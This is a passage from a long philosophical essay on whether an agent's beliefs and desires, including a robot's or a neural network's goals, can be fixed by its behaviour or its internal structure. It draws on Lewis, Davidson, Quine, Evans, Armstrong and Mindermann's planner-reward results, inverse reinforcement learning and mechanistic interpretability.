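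A change in the theory of choice does more damage. The proof uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how good the world probably is, given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory first divides the worlds by background conditions that the action can't affect, and weights each background by how probable the agent thinks it is beforehand. In Williams's example, someone is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax, and there may be hellfire outside their bubble. With his probabilities adjusted slightly so that they add up to 1, the numbers are:

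| Background | Action | Original probability | Original value | Swapped probability | Swapped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside | Announce | 0.01 | -100 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Hellfire outside | Keep quiet | 0.01 | -100 | 0.01 | -100 |
| Ordinary world | Announce | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | -100 |
| Ordinary world | Keep quiet | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The swap exchanges only the two worlds in which the person makes the announcement. Before the swap, evidential and causal decision theory both give announcing a value of 7.8. The evidential value stays the same after the swap, but the causal value falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-100), or -45, because the swap raises the probability of hellfire from 0.02 to 0.5. Announcing is still better than keeping quiet, which falls to -50, but it would now be worse than a third option with a guaranteed value of 0. Lewis's argument therefore fails under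 causal decision theory, which he favored.

Swapping whole backgrounds fixes this. If both hellfire worlds are swapped with the corresponding ordinary worlds, hellfire has a probability of 0.98, announcing is worth 10 there, and the causal value is 7.8 again. Williams proves that this always works, so the puzzle remains under both theories, though causal decision theory permits fewer swaps.

For an interpretationist, the result threatens to leave no fact about whether Karl has beliefs about distant stars or only about a bubble in which it looks as if there are stars. Lewis had considered two ways to handle equally good interpretations that conflict. We can credit Karl only with the attitudes they all share or, "more daringly", with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. The first policy would give Karl attitudes about his bubble and none about anything beyond it. The second would make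 him both a believer and a disbeliever in distant stars. Lewis and Williams both rejected such outcomes and concluded that an interpretation has to do more than make choices rational in light of the evidence.

### Trading probability against value

Other rival interpretations differ over ordinary events that the agent will soon observe. Suppose the cleaning robot has time to clean either the guest room or the kitchen, and doesn't know whether guests are coming tonight. One interpreter thinks the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to guests coming, while another thinks it assigns 0.8 but cares less about what it gets done on nights when they come.

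To construct the second interpretation from the first, let P(s) be the probability of state s, and V(a, s) the value of doing a in that state. Choose any positive number c(s) for each state, and define

P′(s) = P(s)c(s)/Z and V′(a, s) = V(a, s)/c(s),

where Z is the sum of all the P(s)c(s), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply P′ by V′, c(s) cancels. The new expected utility of every action is therefore the old one divided by Z. Z is the same for all the actions, so their ranking doesn't change.

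Here P is (0.5, 0.5). With c = (4, 1), Z is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and P′ is (0.8, 0.2).

| Interpretation | Action | Value if guests come | Value if nobody comes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests have probability 0.5 | Clean the guest room | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Guests have probability 0.5 | Clean the kitchen | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Guests have probability 0.8 | Clean the guest room | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
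| Guests have probability 0.8 | Clean the kitchen | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

We can use a bet to measure how likely the robot thinks guests are only if we already know that the prize is worth the same to it whether or not they come. Suppose we offer it an extra battery charge if guests come, or the same charge if nobody comes, and it is indifferent between the two offers. If it values the charge equally in both cases, it thinks guests are as likely as not. On the rival interpretation, it thinks the probability of guests is 0.8 but values a charge only a quarter as much on a night with guests. It should then be indifferent too, because 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1.

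More information won't help us tell the two interpretations apart either. If the guests phone to say they are on their way, the robot multiplies the probability of each state by how likely such a call is in that state. It does this on both interpretations, so the factors c(s) still cancel.

The construction works only for states that the agent's actions don't influence. If we applied it to the levers, with "clean" and "dirty" as the states, Z would differ between L and R, and the ranking could change. The rival may also make the agent a poor judge of evidence. If guests have come on 80 of the last 100 nights, an ordinary robot gives them a probability of about 0.8 tonight, while the reweighted one gives them about 0.94. Assuming that the robot responds sensibly to evidence gives an interpreter a reason to prefer 0.8, but the robot's choices alone do not.

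Some decision theorists hoped to avoid the problem by using representation theorems, which show that an agent with sufficiently rich and orderly preferences acts as if it had certain probabilities and utilities. Leonard Savage's version yields a unique set of probabilities, but it relies on outcomes that are worth the same in every state. Williams notes that in Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version, the probabilities and utilities are unique only up to certain transformations. James Joyce thinks this is a defect, because the transformed descriptions represent different states of mind. He proposes starting with the agent's judgments about which events are more likely, as well as its preferences. That would settle the robot's case, since the rival interpretations differ on whether guests are more likely than no guests. But those judgments are themselves beliefs, which the interpreter is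 supposed to work out.

Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, reach a similar conclusion without formulas. They assume that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude. They describe two possible versions of a person named Karl, both of whom have seen a few green emeralds. The bold Karl believes that the next emerald in the quarry will be green, and the cautious Karl thinks it might be blue. Both love emeralds of either color, so both go looking for it. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that the two could share all their desires and dispositions to act but have different beliefs.

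That seems too strong. Suppose the bold Karl is 95 percent sure the emerald is green and the cautious Karl is 60 percent sure. Each can choose between a bet that pays a prize if the emerald is green and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the same prize. The bold Karl should take the bet and the cautious Karl should take the lottery. They would choose alike only if the prize's value depended on the emerald's color for at least one of them, and then their desires would differ. Buchanan and Dogramaci's more general argument avoids this problem. Practical rationality requires only that beliefs and desires fit together, so an interpreter can almost always keep a permissible belief by using the reweighting formula to find desires that match it.

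### Planners and rewards

All these rival interpretations describe an agent that chooses rationally. Real agents make mistakes, and an interpreter who allows for them can also vary how the agent turns its beliefs and desires into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns those scores into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All the agent's biases and errors are part of the planner. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

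They also assume that the interpreter already knows the agent's entire policy, π, so watching the agent longer would add nothing. Every possible reward is still compatible with π, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Suppose the lever robot actually wants the room clean and plans well, so that pulling L scores 0.9 and pulling R scores 0.3. At least four other pairs of a desire and a way of planning would also make it pull L.

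| Pair | Reward | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| True pair | 0.9 for L, 0.3 for R | Takes the best option |
| Double negation | -0.9 for L, -0.3 for R | Takes the worst option |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Pulls L whatever the reward |
| Greedy planner | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner | -1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

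The double negation works for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (-p)(R) = p(-R), so that it treats every reward as its opposite. Then (-p)(-R) = p(R) = π. For every account in which someone pursues their goals with a certain competence, there is another in which they have the opposite goals and fail at them just as systematically. The earlier robot that wanted dirt was mistaken about the levers, but a robot with the negated planner and reward knows that L cleans the room and pulls it even though it hates a clean room.

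The last three pairs are degenerate, meaning that either the planner or the reward explains almost nothing about the robot's choices. On the indifferent account, the robot wants nothing and pulls L by reflex. On the greedy account, it wants to do exactly what it does, so it can never make a mistake.

The regret of someone trying to help the agent is the gap between the best result the helper could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both measured by the agent's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that for any policy the helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. The helper can't rule that reward out, because every reward is compatible with the agent's behavior.

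### Why the simplest account need not be the true one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help us decide which beliefs and desires produced a set of choices. Scientists often use simplicity to settle this kind of ambiguity. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose a simple one.

They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the robot's policy is 1,000 bits long, and that each basic operation, such as running a planner on a reward or negating both, takes 20 bits. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so if a pair were shorter than about 980 bits, we could use it to write the policy in fewer than 1,000, which is impossible. We can construct each degenerate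 pair from the policy with a few basic operations, so each is only slightly longer than 1,000 bits and therefore close to the shortest possible.

The double negation is never more than about 20 bits longer than the pair it negates, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite either. The true pair roughly ties with the degenerate ones if it is about 1,000 bits long, and is less simple than they are if it is much longer.

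Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an accurate account of a person's goals and mistakes is much longer than the shortest account that fits the same behavior, because it must describe the mistakes in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument or when the questions come in a different order. An account that matches human judgment must therefore include facts about whoever is judging, which the person's policy doesn't contain.

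This evidence is about people, and a machine could be different. The shortest description of a chess program's moves is probably the program itself, with its search procedure and its rule for scoring positions. If so, the true pair of planner and reward would be about as short as any other, but it would still only tie with the degenerate pairs, because the shortest planner that ignores its reward would contain the same search procedure and scoring rule.

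The argument depends partly on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the true pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations be short to write. That seems fair, since designing such a language would require already knowing the true pair.

People can judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. These assumptions serve much the same purpose as Davidson's principle of charity.

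### When the planner is known

If the interpreter does know how rational the agent is, inferring its reward from behavior is an established machine learning problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, and the remaining ambiguity is much smaller. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, only redescribes the same preferences, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit redescribes the same temperature.

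Another ambiguity is less innocent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that expert behavior determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". A potential Φ gives each state a number. The altered reward adds the potential of the state the agent is about to enter and subtracts the potential of the state it is leaving:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

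where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where the action might lead, and β discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, the additions and subtractions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can change.

Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 10 for starting work in the bedroom and can get there through the hall or the kitchen. On the hall route, it loses 2 when it enters the hall and 1 when it leaves, for a total of 7. On the kitchen route, it loses 1 altogether, for a total of 9. If we give the hall a potential of 3 and ignore discounting, the robot gains 3 for the step into the hall and loses 3 for the step out. The totals are still 7 and 9, so it still goes through the kitchen.

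Then builders remove the hall, so that the same step leads straight into the bedroom. On the original reward, that route is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the robot keeps using the kitchen. On the altered reward, the robot gains the 3 and never loses it, so the route is worth 11 and the robot switches. The two rewards, which were impossible to tell apart in the old house, now predict different behavior. (If the interpreter attaches the 3 to being in the hall, and not to the step, it disappears along with the hall and the predictions agree again.) Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think an interpreter can resolve this kind of ambiguity by observing a rational agent in enough environments. They say that the ambiguity between planners and rewards is worse because more environments may not help.

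The lecture note also describes two normalizations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that single out one reward. An econometrician might stipulate that a certain action is worth 0 in every state. This makes the reward unique, but it is another assumption that behavior can't confirm. Joar Skalse and colleagues have studied this partial identifiability alongside the changes to a reward that don't change the best policy. More recently, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) examines how to cope with the ambiguity that remains.

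### Which rivals predict different conduct

Some rival interpretations predict the same behavior for the agent as it is, but different behavior if someone changed it. Fixing any flaws in the robot's planning would change nothing if it wants the room clean and already plans well, but would make it pull R if it wants the room dirty and always picks the worst option. The table therefore separates new situations for the same agent from other differences between the rivals.

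| Rival | Different conduct in new situations? | What else is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Wants dirt, with inverted beliefs about the levers | Yes, once the robot sees the room | Which outcome it wants |
| Swapped lofts, bubbles and distant mud | No, unless the agent becomes able to observe or affect what was out of reach | What it believes and wants beyond its reach |
| Reweighted probabilities and values | No, if its actions can't influence the states | How likely it thinks an event is, and how much it cares |
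| Double negation | No | Whether a helper should promote its goal or the opposite, and what repairing its planner would do |
| Degenerate planners and rewards | No | Whether it has any goal apart from doing what it does |
| Reward altered by a potential | Sometimes, if the same actions start to lead elsewhere | Which steps it values along the way |
| Rescaled reward | No | Nothing, because this is only a redescription |

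## Which rivals internal structure rules out

A robot that only stores the instruction "pull L" can behave exactly like one that works out which lever cleans better, but anyone who opened both would expect to find a difference. Quine and Davidson both considered what an interpreter could learn by looking inside a speaker, and thought it would add very little.

### Quine's foreign physicist

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had made too much of "gavagai". His main argument starts from physics. He thought that even if we knew every observable fact about every time and place, whether or not anybody was there to look, more than one physical theory would fit those facts. In a world that obeys Newton's laws, for example, no observation could distinguish theory A, in which the universe as a whole is at rest, from theory B, in which it drifts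 in a straight line at one meter per second, because everything would move in the same way relative to everything else.

A translator who accepts A can still translate a foreign physicist as believing either A or B, since both translations match his observation sentences to hers. If one translation is much simpler, she will prefer it. If both are hopelessly roundabout, she may credit him with neither theory. But if both are only moderately roundabout, in different places, she has no basis for choosing. New data won't help, because A and B fit the same data, and neither will questioning him, because she would have to translate his answers.

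Quine gave one paragraph to the idea of looking inside the physicist's head. He wrote that "the problem is not one of hidden facts" of the kind that brain physiology might uncover. He thought it reasonable to expect a distinct mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction people can express in everyday mental vocabulary. He doubted that it made sense to ask whether the physicist really believes A or B.

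How far this indeterminacy spreads depends on how much of physics is left open by observation. Someone who thinks observation leaves open only the most theoretical parts has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those parts. Quine extended the indeterminacy to everyday talk about ordinary objects.

In *Determinacy of Translation*, McGinn defends Chomsky's reply that Quine's indeterminacy is only underdetermination. It is logically possible that space is Einsteinian whenever anyone tests it and Newtonian the rest of the time, but nobody concludes from this that space has no definite nature. McGinn finds indeterminacy about minds even less credible, because people also have a first-person view of their own minds. Martin and Smith (1974) trace Quine's indeterminacy to the guesswork in every inference from observation to theory, which would make it no more a problem for translation than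 for any other theory based on observation.

Quine replied to Chomsky that both translations would still fit every truth about nature. Those truths include everything about the physicist's brain, so Quine needs a reason to think that none of them favors either translation. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) finds one in his view of claims about reference. On this view, saying that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to cabbages means only that some scheme for pairing his words with ours includes that pair and fits all his observable behavior. If a translation implies nothing more than this, facts about the brain are irrelevant. But if it also implies something about how the physicist thinks, facts about his brain could count against it.

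Suppose we can follow every step of the physicist's velocity calculations, and he never adds anything for the drift of the universe. An interpreter might still credit him with B by claiming that he adds the drift silently. This is a structural rival, an interpretation that credits the system with a different internal organization, and looking inside shows that it is false. The interpreter might instead claim that the physicist doesn't need to add anything, because the number 0 in his calculations already stands for a speed of one meter per second. This is a relabeling rival, which keeps the internal organization but assigns different contents to its parts, so following his calculations does not refute it.

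### An artificial man

Davidson's "The Material Mind" (1973, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) describes an artificial man named Art, who looks and acts human. Art's makers synthesized him from common materials. They know every physical detail of how he works and can explain each of his movements in physical terms. Davidson argued that the makers would learn much less about Art's psychology from this knowledge than they might expect.

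He began by accepting that every particular mental event is a physical event, and that two events can't differ mentally unless they differ physically. If anything, this helps his opponents, because wherever Art could have believed one thing or another, there is some physical difference to find, though it may lie outside Art.

Davidson's second premise is that no strict laws connect mental kinds of event with physical kinds. The makers might be able to describe each of Art's beliefs physically, one at a time, but have no physical description that fits all beliefs that Beethoven died in Vienna and nothing else. In a later essay, Davidson gave the example of a man counting sheep as he falls asleep, with goats slipping in among them. The man has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat" but can still number the animals. He can correctly list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but the list won't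 help him make a general claim, such as that goats have horns.

This premise matters less to someone interpreting a single machine. Davidson allowed that Art's makers could match mental with physical descriptions for any finite set of events, and they may want to know only about Art. Engineers can find out what a register in one model of calculator holds without a law that covers all possible calculators. Still, each match needs a mental description, which the makers can't get from physics.

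Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, questioned the premise itself. Suppes had run experiments on decision making with Davidson more than two decades earlier. He called "The Material Mind" a classic and agreed that psychology doesn't reduce to physics, but complained that Davidson had proved nothing in detail. Davidson had contrasted psychology with physics, whose statistical laws come out of the theory and give sharp probabilities. Suppes answered with a model of how children learn mathematical concepts. A child either has or hasn't learned the concept. A child who has learned it always answers correctly, and one who hasn't gets the answer right with probability p. On each trial, a child who hasn't yet learned the concept does so with probability c. The chance of a correct answer on trial n is then

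1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.5 on the first trial to 0.6 on the second and 0.68 on the third. Nobody can directly observe the moment of learning, but the model predicts the whole pattern of errors. This is a substantive law about an internal state, but it doesn't determine what the state is about. A child who has learned to pick out triangles with two equal sides will produce the same curve as one who has learned to pick out triangles with two equal angles, because these are the same triangles.

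Davidson's third premise is that an interpreter has to make sense of many attitudes at once. The makers could find out exactly which sights and sounds cause Art to utter "That's a whale". But his other beliefs and what he means by "mammal" would affect what he uttered if he learned that the thing wasn't a mammal, or if the whale looked upside down and he believed he was wearing inverting glasses. Davidson therefore concluded that we can't match the criteria for "whale" with some fixed part of Art's brain.

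That is a good argument against finding a whale detector and stopping there. But the makers can study all of Art. If they know which state he enters on hearing that something isn't a mammal, they can put him in that state, show him the whale and record his answer. Davidson conceded that disassembling a machine would save its interpreters from setting up experiments. He called this shortcut unimportant because it would reveal only what the machine would do in fully specified circumstances. But taking Art apart would also show which of his abilities depend on the same part, and Davidson didn't discuss that.

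Davidson conceded that if we found a radio receiver inside Art and learned that another person was sending signals to make him move, we would no longer be tempted to credit Art with a mind. Art's movements would be the same as before, so a fact about what is inside him can overturn an interpretation that fits everything he does. The example concerns whether Art has any beliefs at all, but it is hard to see why such facts could never bear on which beliefs he has.

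### Knowing the program

In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), Davidson argued that even complete knowledge of a thinking computer's program wouldn't tell us what the computer thinks. A program specifies in formal terms which inputs the machine accepts, what it does with them and what it produces, but not what any of its elements stand for. A computer may tell a traveler that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but Davidson denied that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought designers could in principle add whatever was missing, but they would have to add a great deal before the computer had even one belief.

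He was right that a formal description doesn't come with labels. The weights of the staircase network would be the same if it were comparing referees' votes. But a formal description does include which steps depend on which, and an interpretation can get those dependencies wrong.

Another premise is that thought needs a history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognize his friends and answer questions in English. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because nothing in it traces back to encounters with people, dogs or anything else. If he was right, two beings could match in every internal state although only one was thinking, and an interpreter couldn't tell which one by looking inside. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Someone who does accept it can still give the interpreter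 the history too, as Lewis did with Karl, and the developers of a neural network usually have some record of its training.

Davidson's last premise concerns rationality. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu ought to believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she seems to deny it, the interpreter has probably misunderstood her, because we identify beliefs partly by their logical relations to other beliefs. Physicists, by contrast, don't have to find quarks rational. The premise is plausible, but internal facts still matter. One woman may answer questions about both claims from a single internal state, something like a mental map, while another has memorized two separate sentences and could forget one but keep the other. Both are equally rational today, so an interpreter who cares about the difference has to look at how they produce their answers.

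Together, Davidson's arguments make a strong case that internal facts alone can't establish an interpretation, but they leave open whether those facts can refute one.

### A hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described a case where they could, in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). His language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". "a" refers to John, "b" refers to Harry, "F" means bald and "G" means happy. A sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are exactly a hundred of them. Here are two theories of what they mean:

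| Theory | Number of axioms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence theory | 100, one for each sentence | "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald |
| Word theory | 21, one for each word and one for combining them | "a" refers to John; "F" applies to bald people; a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name refers to |

Both theories give the same truth conditions for all hundred sentences, so nothing a fluent speaker says or accepts favors one over the other. Quine argued that in such cases it makes no sense to ask which set of rules guides the speaker, unless the speaker can state them.

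Evans proposed reading each axiom as a claim that the speaker has a disposition with a single underlying state. If the sentence theory is right about someone, she has a separate state for understanding each of the hundred sentences. If the word theory is right, one state helps explain how she understands all ten sentences that contain "a", and another helps explain how she understands all ten that contain "F". Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* that, on this view, the form of a good theory of meaning has to reflect the causal structure of physical states, presumably in the speaker's brain.

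The two theories make different predictions about learning. Suppose someone has learned the ten sentences that contain "a" and the ten that contain "F". That makes 19 sentences, because "Fa" is in both groups. She has now met every word in the language. She may well understand the other 81 sentences without more teaching if the word theory describes her, but she will have to learn them one by one if the sentence theory does.

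The two theories also predict different effects of brain injury. If the word theory is right, a speaker who loses the state for "a" will stop understanding all ten sentences containing it but still understand the other ninety. If the sentence theory is right, she could lose "Fa" and still understand "Ga". This evidence isn't conclusive, because ten separate states might lie next to each other in the brain, where one injury could destroy them all. Evans therefore thought the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of how the speaker understands sentences, which would show whether the same state is involved whenever she hears "a". In a neural network, researchers can look for such a state by switching off one part at a time.

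Martin Davies extended the method to a third theory, which has twenty axioms and no separate rule for combining words. Instead, each predicate axiom includes its own rule. Under the axiom for "F", for example, a sentence joining a name to "F" is true if and only if the person named is bald. Evidence from learning and injury may not distinguish this theory from the word theory, but changes in the language can. Suppose the community starts using every sentence to talk about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John was bald. A speaker with one general rule could pick up the change from a few sentences with "F" and apply it to all hundred sentences, while a speaker whose rule is spread over ten predicate axioms would have to revise each axiom separately.

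Davies generalized this into the mirror constraint, which requires a theory to derive the meanings of sentences in a way that mirrors the causal structure of the speaker's understanding. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the constraint against Crispin Wright, who had criticized Evans's account, and argues that Wright's alternative presupposes it.

Evans didn't think the states he was describing were beliefs. He compared a person who believes a food is poisonous with a rat that avoids the food because it once made the rat sick. The rat's state only keeps it away from the food, while the person can use her belief to protect her children, murder an enemy or kill herself. A speaker's state for "a" is more like the rat's, because she uses it only to speak and understand the language. Internal structure can therefore show that a speaker has one state where a rival theory claims ten, without showing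 that the state is a propositional attitude.

### Stored conversations

The same year, in "Psychologism and Behaviorism", the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds intelligent conversations without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour, the machine converses as sensibly as its programmers could. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

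Nobody could build Block's machine, though he needed it to be possible only in principle. Even if people had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of thirty turns, its list would need at least 10³⁰ conversations. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is far too few to hold a separate reply for each conversation. This storage limit rules out a complete table in a real network, but not smaller tables of replies to common questions working alongside some other process.

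In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) criticizes a team at Microsoft for overlooking how behavior comes about. In 2023, the team gave the language model GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychologists' research on intelligence and judged from its answers that it showed sparks of general intelligence. To guard against memorized solutions, the team asked for unusual combinations of skills. Grzankowski replies that when a child or a crow passes such a test, we already know from evolutionary biology and from examining brains that its brain resembles an adult human's in important ways. We have no such knowledge about a language model, so he recommends studying its weights and activations directly.

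One of his examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic about a century ago. Asked for seven times two, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times, but he was responding to small movements his handler made unintentionally. Investigators discovered this from his behavior alone, because Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Block's machine doesn't fail in this way within its hour, so only its internal workings can reveal what it is.

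### Inside the lever robot

The lever robot always pulls L, and several pairs of a planner and a reward fit that behavior. Suppose it works in three rooms, and consider three ways to build it. The first robot stores a reply for each room, as a 1 for L and a 0 for R, and pulls the lever with the larger number. The second works out a score for each lever. It multiplies its estimate of how likely the lever is to leave the room clean by one number for what a clean room is worth, and pulls the lever with the higher score. A clean room is worth 1 and a dirty one is worth 0, so these are the scores:

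| Room | Score for L | Score for R | L leads by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The third robot stores these six scores in a table instead of calculating them. All three robots pull L in every room, but they respond differently when an engineer changes the numbers inside them.

| Change | Stored replies | Stored scores | Calculated scores |
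|---|---|---|---|
| Set L's final number in the kitchen to -1 | Switches to R in the kitchen | Switches to R in the kitchen | Switches to R in the kitchen |
| Add 0.25 to R's final number in every room | Never switches | Switches to R in the hall | Switches to R in the hall |
| Change what a clean room is worth from 1 to -1 | Has no such number | Has no such number | Switches to R in every room |

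The first change doesn't help the engineer identify the robot. The second shows whether L's lead varies from room to room. In the hall, R's score rises to 0.65, overtaking L's 0.6, while stored replies always give L a lead of 1. Only the third change distinguishes calculated scores from stored ones, because it shows that the choices in all three rooms depend on a single state. Evans wanted the same kind of evidence for "a".

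In a real network, such a number may be spread over thousands of weights, and the network may use a table for familiar rooms and a calculation for new ones. Showing that a shared state exists is also much easier than showing that none does, because researchers who fail to find one may have looked in the wrong place.

To use these results against planner-reward pairs, we have to assume that a pair's planner and reward must each correspond to something inside the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of a compatible pair doesn't require this, though the mirror constraint requires it of theories of meaning. Under this assumption, a pair implies something about the inside of the robot that the engineer can test.

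| Pair | Robot that calculates scores | Robot that stores replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wants clean rooms and picks the best option | Fits | Ruled out |
| Wants nothing and pulls L by reflex | Ruled out | Fits |
| Wants to do whatever it does | Ruled out | Fits |
| Wants to avoid whatever it does and picks the worst option | Ruled out | Fits, if a stored 1 stands for a reward of -1 |
| Wants dirty rooms and picks the worst option | Fits, if a high score measures how bad an option is | Ruled out |

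The reflex account fails for the calculating robot because the account's planner would pull L whatever the reward, while the robot pulls R when what a clean room is worth is changed. The next two accounts fail because the rewards they assign to the two levers differ by 1 in every room, while the actual differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Internal access therefore rules out all the degenerate pairs for this robot, which no observation of its behavior could do.

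Access to the internals of the robot that stores replies rules out the explanation most people would have guessed, that it wants a clean room. Nothing in the robot estimates how clean a room will be, so it has no state that could count as wanting a clean one. The robot may still want something else. An interpreter could read its 1s and 0s as a list of instructions or as rewards for pulling the lever it pulls anyway, and the engineer has no further intervention that could decide between the two readings.

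The last row of the table is the most troubling. The engineer can rule out that the calculating robot stores -0.9 and -0.3 and picks the lower number, because adding to R's score makes the robot more likely to pull R. But an interpreter can agree that the robot stores 0.9 and 0.3 and picks the higher number, and still claim that these numbers measure how bad each option is. On this interpretation, the robot hates clean rooms and always chooses the option it likes least. This interpretation fits the parts the engineer found and the robot's response to every intervention.

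The same thing happens with the interpretation that Karl takes coffee because he wants mud in another galaxy and believes that coffee produces it. On this interpretation, Karl has a desire and a separate belief, so someone with full access to him could look for two states and try to change the belief while leaving the desire alone. If a single state makes him take the coffee, the interpretation includes one state too many. The interpreter could then get the number right by dropping the separate belief and claiming that the single state is a desire for coffee-with-distant-mud.

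### What a permuted theory keeps

Evans's language shows why relabeling rivals survive. If we arrange the ten people in a ring, with Harry right after John, and permute the word theory in the same way as the campers' language, "a" refers to Harry and "F" applies to anyone whose predecessor in the ring is bald. "Fa" is therefore still true if and only if John is bald. The permuted theory also still has ten axioms for names, ten for predicates and one for combining them.

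| Evidence | Sentence theory or word theory? | Word theory or permuted word theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Understands 81 new sentences after learning nineteen | Favors the word theory | Fits both |
| Loses all ten sentences with "a" at once | Favors the word theory | Fits both |
| Picks up a change from a few sentences and applies it to all hundred | Favors the word theory | Fits both |
| One internal state is active whenever she hears "a" | Favors the word theory | Fits both |

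The permuted theory doesn't require the speaker to figure out who comes next to whom in the ring. It mentions the ring only because English has no short word for the people to whom "F" would apply. The speaker still has one state for "F" and one for "a", and they combine in the same way as before. So an interpreter who found no reasoning about the ring in her brain couldn't reject the theory on structural grounds.

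Detailed maps of the speaker's internal states therefore can't settle which interpretation is right if they show only how many states there are and how each affects the others. Destroying the state for "a" makes her lose the same ten sentences whether it stands for John or Harry.

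## How relabeling rivals return inside the network

An interpreter can permute what a neural network's states stand for, just as the permuted word theory does with what a speaker's words stand for. But people who work on networks also use "permutation" to mean rearranging a network's parts in a way that doesn't affect what the network represents.

### Three operations called permutation

Suppose an engineer swaps the two internal units of the staircase network and moves each unit's weights with it. The output was the first unit's value minus twice the second's. It is now the second's minus twice the first's, which is the same number for every setting of the switches. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function in all of them. Someone who had noted that the second unit detects both switches being up would only have to change "second" to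 "first".

The engineer could also leave the network unchanged and reinterpret what its states represent. So far, an input of 1 has meant that a switch is up. Suppose it instead means that the switch is down.

| Inputs | Usual reading | Flipped reading | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both down | Both up | Off |
| 1 and 0 | Top up, bottom down | Top down, bottom up | On |
| 0 and 1 | Top down, bottom up | Top up, bottom down | On |
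| 1 and 1 | Both up | Both down | Off |

On both readings, the network turns the lamp on when exactly one switch is up. If the flipped reading is right, the network is always wrong about every switch, but its errors cancel out. The weights, the activations and the effects of every intervention are the same either way. To reject the flipped reading, an interpreter has to look at the actual switches and assume the network is usually right about them, which is a form of Davidson's charity.

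Permuting reference in the world is harder to detect. Let f exchange the top and bottom switches, as the campers' permutation exchanged people. On the usual reading, a 1 in the first input means the top switch is up. On the swapped reading, it means the bottom switch is at the other end of the stairs from a switch that is up. Each condition is true exactly when the other is, so the network makes no mistakes on the swapped reading, and charity gives no reason to reject it.

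In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend separating a representation's vehicle (the internal component that represents) from its content (the condition it represents). Reordering units moves the vehicles but doesn't change their contents. Only the flipped and swapped readings change contents, so only they are rival interpretations.

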